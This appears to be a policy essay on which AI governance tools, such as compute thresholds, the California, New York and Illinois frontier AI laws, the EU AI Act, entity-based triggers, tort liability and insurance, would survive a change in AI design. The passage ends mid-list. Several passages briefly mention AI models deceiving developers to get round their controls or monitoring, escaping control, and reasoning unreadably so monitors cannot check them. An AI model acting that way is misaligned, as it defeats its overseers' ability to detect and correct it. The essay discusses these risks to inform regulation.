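# AI Governance Tools That Do Not Depend on AI Architecture

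## Why a change in AI design matters for regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that people use to try to steer how AI systems are made and used. Since 2024, several governments have passed laws on the most capable systems because they worry that one might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. To determine which systems their laws cover, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use the amount of computation that went into training. This measure suits very large language models, which a few rich companies make at great expense, but it may work poorly for other kinds of AI.

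An AI system's architecture is its basic design and the way it learns. A paradigm shift is a change in which architecture or training method produces the most capable AI. Some governance tools should survive a shift better than others. For instance, a court can award damages to an injured person without knowing how many calculations went into the product that caused the injury. A rule is architecture-agnostic when what it covers, what it requires and the evidence needed to apply it do not depend on how developers built the AI.

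### Models, systems and training

A model is the part of an AI product that learns. It consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is the finished product, which combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window, filters against harmful content and web access. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models.

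Most leading models share one design, the transformer, which uses an "attention" mechanism to determine which parts of an input matter most. In pretraining, developers run an enormous quantity of text, and often images and audio, through the model and adjust its weights when it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined outputs. Developers then improve the base model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the computation performed each time somebody uses the finished model.

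Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The threshold in EU law is 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The three American states set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

### Why the language-model paradigm suited regulators

For several years, the dependable way to get a better model was to pretrain a bigger one on more data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls this the pretraining paradigm and explains why it made regulation easier. Training at that scale takes scarce chips and electricity, so officials can track both to tell who is training a large model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of developers. Regulators could therefore focus on a few companies well able to bear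 the burden of regulation, and leave users and small firms mostly alone.

Progress was also roughly predictable. Engineers measure a model's error in pretraining as cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. The loss is higher when the model gave that fragment a lower probability. Researchers found that the average loss falls steadily as compute and data grow together in suitable proportions, a regularity they named scaling laws. A company could therefore estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it, and a government could estimate roughly how capable upcoming models would be. Lower loss corresponds reasonably well to better performance on useful tasks, but the estimates were never exact, and models have occasionally shown abilities that nobody forecast.

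A compute threshold is also easy to administer. California's law requires a yearly review of its own definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third. A test for dangerous abilities does worse, if only because developers can't run it until the model exists.

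US federal policy rested on the same assumption. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the training thresholds in state bills back to that order.

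### Reasoning models as a partial shift

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and then o3, known as reasoning models. Before answering, these models generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which they can break a problem into parts and compare alternatives. More steps require more computation at inference. Developers also train models to reason this way, often with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. Scores on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science rose sharply without a correspondingly larger pretraining run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the approach within months with its R1 model.

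Caputo wrote soon afterwards, when news reports said leading companies were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs. One suspected cause was a shortage of text. By one estimate, the world's stock of text was about 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and leading models already seemed to be using around 15 trillion. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits, but argued that if capability stopped tracking pretraining scale, rules based on that scale would no longer fit.

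The EU's threshold counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, so a model that owes much of its ability to inference could stay below it unless officials stretched the meaning of training compute. EU law also lets the European Commission designate a model because of its capabilities, but Caputo doubted that this would be enough in practice. An office with limited staff needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine, so the numerical threshold was likely to matter more than its legal status as a presumption suggests.

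The number of companies that regulators need to watch might also grow. If pretraining reached a ceiling, which Caputo calls the pretraining frontier, followers would catch up with the leaders in pretraining, demand for the scarcest chips would ease, and many firms might try different methods of getting past the ceiling. Supervision that depends on knowing which few companies matter would start to miss some. Export controls on chips would weaken too, because access to those chips would no longer decide who was ahead. Caputo also considered the opposite outcome, in which large companies keep their lead by finding new things to scale, such as inference, artificially generated training data or automated research.

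The evidence since then is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements over 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, but also that larger pretraining runs continued to improve models. Developers had meanwhile announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. So compute still increases capability, and the shortage of text has not stopped pretraining. But the link between *training* compute and capability has weakened, and a law with a training compute threshold relies on that link.

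Legislators have addressed part of this problem. The three state laws count computation from the original training run and from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not computation at inference. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and warrant further legislation.

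### Other changes under discussion

Reasoning models still use the transformer architecture and still need many chips. A larger change in AI design could take several forms, and researchers disagree about which, if any, will happen.

A new design could let small models do what now takes large ones. Developers can already use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues cite work that produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger teacher, it can spread existing abilities but cannot by itself advance the most capable models. A more efficient architecture would not have that limit. Caputo concedes that if small models became capable of serious harm, watching a select group of companies would no longer be enough.

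Another possible design change is learning after release. Companies already update released models with further rounds of fine-tuning. A system that learned continually from its own use could become very different from the version its developer tested.

An agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, keep notes and use tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. Several agents working together might be able to do things that none of the underlying models could do alone, which would be a problem for a law that attaches its duties to a "model".

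Finally, a new design could make a model's reasoning unreadable to humans. Chains of thought today are largely in ordinary language, so a person or a monitoring program can check them for signs of trouble. A model could in principle do the same reasoning in internal numbers and leave no text to inspect.

### Acting before harm and after it

An *ex ante* measure, such as a licence to train a model, acts before harm occurs, and an *ex post* measure, such as a lawsuit, acts afterwards. Choosing between them is difficult for AI because of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A possible paradigm shift in AI design makes acting early riskier, because policymakers have to guess what the technology will look like.

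Six tools seem to require less guessing:

- Liability makes a company pay for harm that its AI causes, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care beforehand.
- Mandatory incident reporting obliges a developer to tell a public authority about serious events and, in some schemes, about near misses, which caused little or no harm but could have caused a great deal.
- Post-market monitoring is a developer's continuing, planned collection of data on how its system behaves after release.
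- Whistleblower protection stops a company from silencing or punishing workers who disclose dangers or breaches of the law.
- A published safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them.
- An outcome-based standard sets a result, such as a maximum level of risk, and leaves the method open.

Liability, incident reporting and post-market monitoring work mainly ex post, while safety frameworks and outcome-based standards work mainly ex ante. Whistleblower protection can be either, because an employee may raise the alarm before a release or after an accident. The distinction is blurry for other tools too. For example, a report about one accident may help prevent another.

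Some people wary of heavy regulation already support part of this list. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

### Four laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American laws as following a single regulatory template. Each defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a step towards entity-based regulation, which assigns duties to a company based on its characteristics or spending. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that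 a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

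New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further rules, while the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Older accounts may describe an earlier version of the act. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a version that covered developers spending $100 million or more on compute, but the final act uses a revenue threshold instead.

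Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same scope and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, its requirements for a safety framework and an independent audit don't start until 1 January 2028. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security shares oversight with the Attorney General, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties in court.

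The European Union's AI Act is much broader and covers many kinds of AI products. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have special duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. These providers can use a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help them comply, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

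An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some of the EU AI Act's deadlines when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the main duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators wanted the necessary technical standards in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The regulation did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, or the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, when the AI Office took on its full enforcement role (ComplexDiscovery, 2026).

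In all four laws, at least some duties that have little to do with architecture apply only above a threshold that depends heavily on it. An incident report under SB 53 describes what a model did, and any kind of AI could give rise to one, but only a company whose training run passed 10²⁶ operations has to file it. This raises the questions of which of the six tools would keep working after a paradigm shift and whether they would be enough.

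## What makes a rule independent of AI architecture

Any rule about AI has three parts, and a change in AI design can disrupt one without affecting the others. The trigger is the fact that brings a company or system under the rule. The content is what the rule requires. The evidence is what someone must be able to observe for the rule to work, such as an injury, a test result or a company's accounts. Few rules are fully architecture-agnostic, meaning that legislators would not need to rewrite any of the three parts if developers replaced large language models with something else.

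### Trigger, content and evidence in practice

California's duty to report incidents has mostly neutral content and a trigger that is not neutral at all. Under SB 53, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in full, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

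- harm that results from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Any kind of AI could kill people or get out of their control, so most of this content would still apply after a paradigm shift. The item about weights is narrower, because SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. That definition covers every neural network, but not a system whose abilities lay largely in program code it had written for itself. If a thief copied that code, the item would not apply.

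Only some of the evidence that a rule relies on is independent of architecture. A death can be observed however the system that caused it was designed, but a developer needs some way to detect deception, and one current way is to read the model's chain of thought.

The duty's trigger keeps it from being independent of architecture. Each of the four items refers, directly or through another definition, to a "frontier model", so all four depend on the compute threshold. The same event caused by a smaller model would not legally be a critical safety incident. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it, and a company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duty to report.

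Other rules depend on AI architecture because of what they require. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), a summary of workshops held by two Washington think tanks, discusses a government registry of advanced models. Developers would report test results and risk management practices, which would make sense for any kind of AI. They would also report training compute and the number of parameters, from which officials might learn very little about a new design. Toner and Fist warn that new approaches to AI might use compute "differently or less".

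A rule can depend on architecture even if its trigger does not. Suppose a law required every company with revenue above $500 million to check its models' chains of thought for signs of deception. The revenue trigger would still apply after any change in model design, but companies could not carry out the duty once models stopped reasoning in readable text.

### Five test cases

Five imagined systems, each based on a change that researchers already discuss, help to show where a rule would break.

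Suppose a small team uses a new design to train a system as capable as the best from the largest companies, and spends a few million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, would not have covered the team, because it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total. For developers above that threshold, it included models distilled from frontier models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final act uses California's definition of a covered model instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains.

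An AI agent may keep learning from its work after a company has tested and released it. After six months, copies in different offices may have quite different abilities. SB 53 counts the compute for material modifications that "the developer applies" to a model, but it is unclear whether this includes learning on a customer's premises. The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but if a model changes slightly every day, there is no obvious point at which a report is due.

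Hundreds of small models, each far below the compute threshold, could divide up a task and together do what none of them can do alone. The company that assembles the group may not have trained any of them. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

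An **unreadable system** leaves no readable chain of thought. It might well be a huge model from a famous company, in which case all the current laws would cover it, but regulators would have no readable reasoning to use as evidence.

A developer might never release its most powerful system, and use it only for its own research or to trade on financial markets. California's SB 53 partly addresses this case. It requires large frontier developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from that use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But an internal system has no customers to complain about it, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

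### The argument for regulating companies

One way to make a trigger less dependent on design is to attach it to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, make the case for this. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The proposal covers only developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, and leaves open whether their duties should be light or heavy. The argument goes roughly as follows:

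1. The main purpose of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to find out what the risks are. Experts disagree about how large they are and when they will arise, so the rules need to apply before anyone has shown that a system is dangerous.
2. Training compute is a worsening guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and o3-mini matched the full-size o1 a few months after o1 came out. Both small models probably fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier.
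3. Training compute is also getting harder to define. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, and everything that a continual learner does after release. If a covered model discovers a far more efficient architecture, they would have to decide whether small models with that architecture count too. States might answer differently, and companies could exploit the gaps.
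4. Dangerous abilities are a poor trigger as well. Researchers dispute how to measure them, and they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look.
5. Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that does.
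6. Regulating the uses of AI puts the burden on the wrong people. Users can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Such laws can also spread very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees it.
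7. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators with no technical training can keep track of them. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, since their products change constantly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a company's characteristics should be the main trigger for regulation, and that its duties should cover all its risky work at the frontier. For example, a company might have to regularly disclose any major new capability in anything it was training, storing or using. Nobody would need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. This would help with the continual learner, the group of small models and the internal system, but only if a large company built them.

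The case against relying on compute alone is stronger than the case against using it at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's legislature cited when it passed SB 53, also advised against using training compute alone but called it perhaps the most attractive measure of cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that legislators can adapt thresholds to reasoning models, and that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that a law could start with a compute trigger and still impose duties on the whole company.

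The main complaint in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier post in Ball's newsletter, was that compute is a cost, so developers will try to use less of it even without a law. The same objection applies to research spending, which is also a cost. A company that finds a cheaper way to build AI may spend the savings on more research, as the leading companies have tended to do, or it may not. Revenue doesn't have this problem, because companies rarely want less of it.

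### The sample trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that this is only an illustration, and that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

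The definition of that research refers to advanced AI models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", which developers train on "extensive, diverse datasets". So a trigger meant to avoid depending on the properties of models still mentions an architecture. The word "particularly" suggests that neural networks are only an example, but a company with an unusual design could argue in court that its architecture was not comparable.

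The reference to datasets may be a bigger problem. A system that learned mainly by acting in simulated worlds might never have had a large, diverse dataset. SB 53 has the same weakness because it covers only models "trained on a broad data set". Drafters could remove these phrases from both texts without much damage, because both also describe the AI's purpose, which is to perform a wide range of tasks.

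The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, comes closer to neutral wording. It counts money spent on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company accounts for it. A "large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on this over the past 36 months and had revenue above $50 million. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion. The bill was pending in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan.

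However, the bill adds these tests to the compute threshold instead of replacing it. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but never used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model would not qualify as a frontier developer of any size. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a new architecture made it possible to train dangerous systems with a hundredth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. By contrast, the European Commission can amend its thresholds to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which notes that SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

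### Evasion and the spread of dangerous capabilities

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this problem. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company to reach its owners, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related firms, and labour and banking law both have tests for whether businesses are under common control. Since only a few companies could plausibly be at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be fairly obvious.

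This seems right for subsidiaries. SB 53 already counts the revenue of affiliates, and New York adopted the same approach, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Several independent companies that each spent $400 million and shared their results by contract would be harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert", but SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so it would not cover such companies. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. Toner and Fist compare them to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

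The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread. If many small companies could make models that help people build biological weapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this, but reply that entity-based regulation would still be necessary because the companies with the most powerful systems would still pose risks of their own, such as new forms of deception during training. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. If the smaller developers were few enough, a second set of entity-based rules might cover them. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier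 AI.

That reply assumes that the most powerful systems will still come from big spenders, with everyone else some way behind. This is reasonable if capabilities spread through copying and distillation, but not if a small team reaches the frontier itself with a cheap system. Regulators applying an entity-based law would then supervise the former leaders closely and not supervise the new one at all.

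### Architecture and industry structure

A rule that doesn't depend on architecture may still depend on industry structure, meaning how many companies can build powerful AI, how rich they are and how they make their money. A rule with a $1 billion spending threshold, for example, need not mention how AI works. But it is useful only as long as dangerous AI is expensive, which depends heavily on architecture. A new design could make dangerous AI cheap enough to fall below the threshold, even though the rule's wording would still make sense.

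Supporters of the current approach often state this assumption openly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends rules based on compute partly because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* for focusing on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. In Caputo's account of pretraining, scale made the industry both predictable and concentrated, which explains why the two kinds of dependence have been easy to confuse.

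Changing a rule's trigger can also replace one dependence with another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York switched from compute spending to revenue in its definition of a large developer. The switch made the definition depend less on how companies train AI and more on how they earn money. The table applies four triggers separately to the test cases, although the actual laws combine some of them.

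| Test case | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training | Revenue above $500 million a year | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Continual learner | Depends on whether later learning counts | Yes, if the developer is rich | Yes, if the developer spends enough | Yes |
| Group of small models | No, if officials count each model separately | Yes, if a rich company runs it | Only if that company also spends heavily on research | Yes, though the cause may be hard to trace |
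| Unreadable system | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes, if the developer is rich | Yes, if the developer spends enough | Yes, though the cause may be hard to trace |
| Internal system | Yes, if it is large enough | No, if the developer earns little | Yes, if the developer spends enough | Yes, if anyone outside finds out |

The choice between revenue and spending as a threshold affects whether a rule covers systems used only inside a company. A well-funded company could spend billions of dollars on a powerful system and sell nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover the company, but the FRONTIER Act would not treat it as a large developer, because it would also need $50 million in revenue. It would therefore be exempt from the duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists among the duties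 of large developers.

A 2026 article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI, like those in American finance, with rules that would bind all frontier developers. Rules from a different regulator would still need a definition of "frontier developer".

Some proposed triggers depend on neither architecture nor the developer's wealth. Toner and Fist's workshops considered performance on tests and how deeply a model had become integrated into society. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes using how independently an agent acts. In principle, any of these could cover the cheap system. But they need evidence that is available later than a training budget is, and effects on society appear only after release. Even then, the developer may not have the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that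 this is especially likely with open models, which anyone can download and run, so someone other than the developer may have to monitor the market.

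## Liability for harm caused by AI

A law that makes companies pay for harm does not have to define a frontier developer, because it applies when harm occurs. Most such law is tort law, which lets an injured person (the claimant) sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two had no contract. Courts can award compensatory damages to make up for the claimant's loss and add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others.

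### What a claimant must prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Following industry practice is not always enough to avoid liability. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary guidance, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already has some legal force, since courts can use it to decide what is reasonable.

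Under strict liability, the claimant must prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that developing frontier AI should count as one, like blasting dynamite or keeping wild animals. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

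Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects argument over the first condition but thinks frontier AI clearly meets the second, "at least with current technology", because training takes so much computation. This kind of strict liability therefore partly depends on architecture. If a new design let thousands of firms train powerful models cheaply, training might come into common usage. Courts could then apply negligence instead, even though many more firms could cause a disaster.

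Product liability applies to companies that make or sell a defective product. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Claimants do not have to prove that carelessness caused a manufacturing fault. For a dangerous design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which reintroduces much of the dispute over whether the company took enough care. Product liability has long been difficult to apply to software, because courts often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product.

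### Deterrence and the judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard model of how liability deters. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and the accident would do harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm that can pay in full bears the same expected cost, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. No official has to know which precautions work, which is a considerable advantage when the technology may change.

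In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell considered a firm that lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that its assets, *a*, are worth less than the harm it might do. The firm cannot lose more than *a*, so it takes too little care. It chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p(x)a*, where *p(x)* is the probability of harm.

A hypothetical AI company worth $200 billion could spend $200 million a year on a precaution that would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society would save an expected $5 billion a year, which is 0.05% of $10 trillion. But the company can lose only $200 billion, so it would save just 0.05% of that, or $100 million a year, and it declines.

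A company worth more than $400 billion would accept, and some AI developers are worth more than that. But even a $1 trillion company would pay no more than $500 million for a precaution worth $5 billion to everyone else.

The example assumes strict liability. A negligence rule could work slightly better, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Taking the precaution would then spare the company the whole 0.1% chance of losing $200 billion, an expected saving of $200 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. This works only if the company expects a court to learn about the precaution and decide that omitting it was negligent.

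### Punitive damages for risks nobody can compensate

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil proposes to "pull forward" liability for these catastrophes into smaller cases. If an accident happens because of a failure that could also have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

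Suppose the $200 million precaution also cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 5%. Ordinary damages for that accident make the precaution worth another $2.5 million to the company, or $102.5 million in total, which is $97.5 million less than it costs. A punitive award of $1.95 billion would close the gap, since the precaution lowers the chance of the accident by five percentage points and 5% of $1.95 billion is $97.5 million.

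That is only the smallest award that makes this one precaution worth taking. Weil's larger aim in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the example, the company could not pay $9.8 trillion of the catastrophic loss. Cutting the chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points is worth $4.9 billion, so the punitive award would have to be $98 billion, nearly half the company's value. A smaller company, or one with rarer small accidents, could not pay its award, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

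American courts would probably not uphold even the smaller award today. It is 39 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it also barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, a group that would include most victims of a catastrophe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposals, accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages and calls for wider use of them. State legislatures could remove some obstacles, such as the usual need to prove malice or recklessness, but they cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

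Another problem is that a jury would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it put the risk ten times lower, the $98 billion award would fall to $9.8 billion, and experts disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil hopes that technical safety researchers can help with these estimates, but the need for them undermines one of the main arguments for liability. The abstract of *AI Governance Under Political Constraints* recommends strict liability because damages track harm that has occurred, so nobody has to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. This is true of compensation, but punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen would still depend on an estimate of the danger.

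Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to further reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A break-in by an escaped agent might qualify, but bad tax advice from a chatbot would not.

Others object to heavy liability in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) observes that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits, and gives Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media as examples. This is a fair warning about the burden of liability, but vaccines and rocket launches also need government approval beforehand, so the public kept some protection in those cases even though it gave up some of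 its ability to sue.

Supporters of liability disagree about how large a role it should play. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability alone is not an effective way to provide public goods, such as safety research that helps every developer, because the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit.

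### Insurance

Insurance can reduce the judgment-proof problem by making more money available for victims. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a version of the proposal that would require developers to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it as their models gained potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then have money at stake. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025), a summary of a RAND panel, reports that insurers can use prices to encourage safety and can require customers to document, test and monitor their AI.

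Developers may struggle to buy enough liability insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as it might need for potential litigation. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable data on past losses, and a paradigm shift in AI would make any data they had gathered less useful. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI developers, alleges that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophe.

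Compulsory insurance could therefore amount to a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that for many businesses, "activities that cannot be insured are effectively prohibited". American nuclear law avoids this through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, as Kierans and colleagues explain, caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap makes the industry insurable and ensures quick payment, but it doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. Because companies are not liable for harm above the cap, the law itself creates what Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem, in which those who cause harm may not pay for all of it.

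### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of property or the destruction of personal data files. Two provisions help with systems that are hard to understand:

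- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
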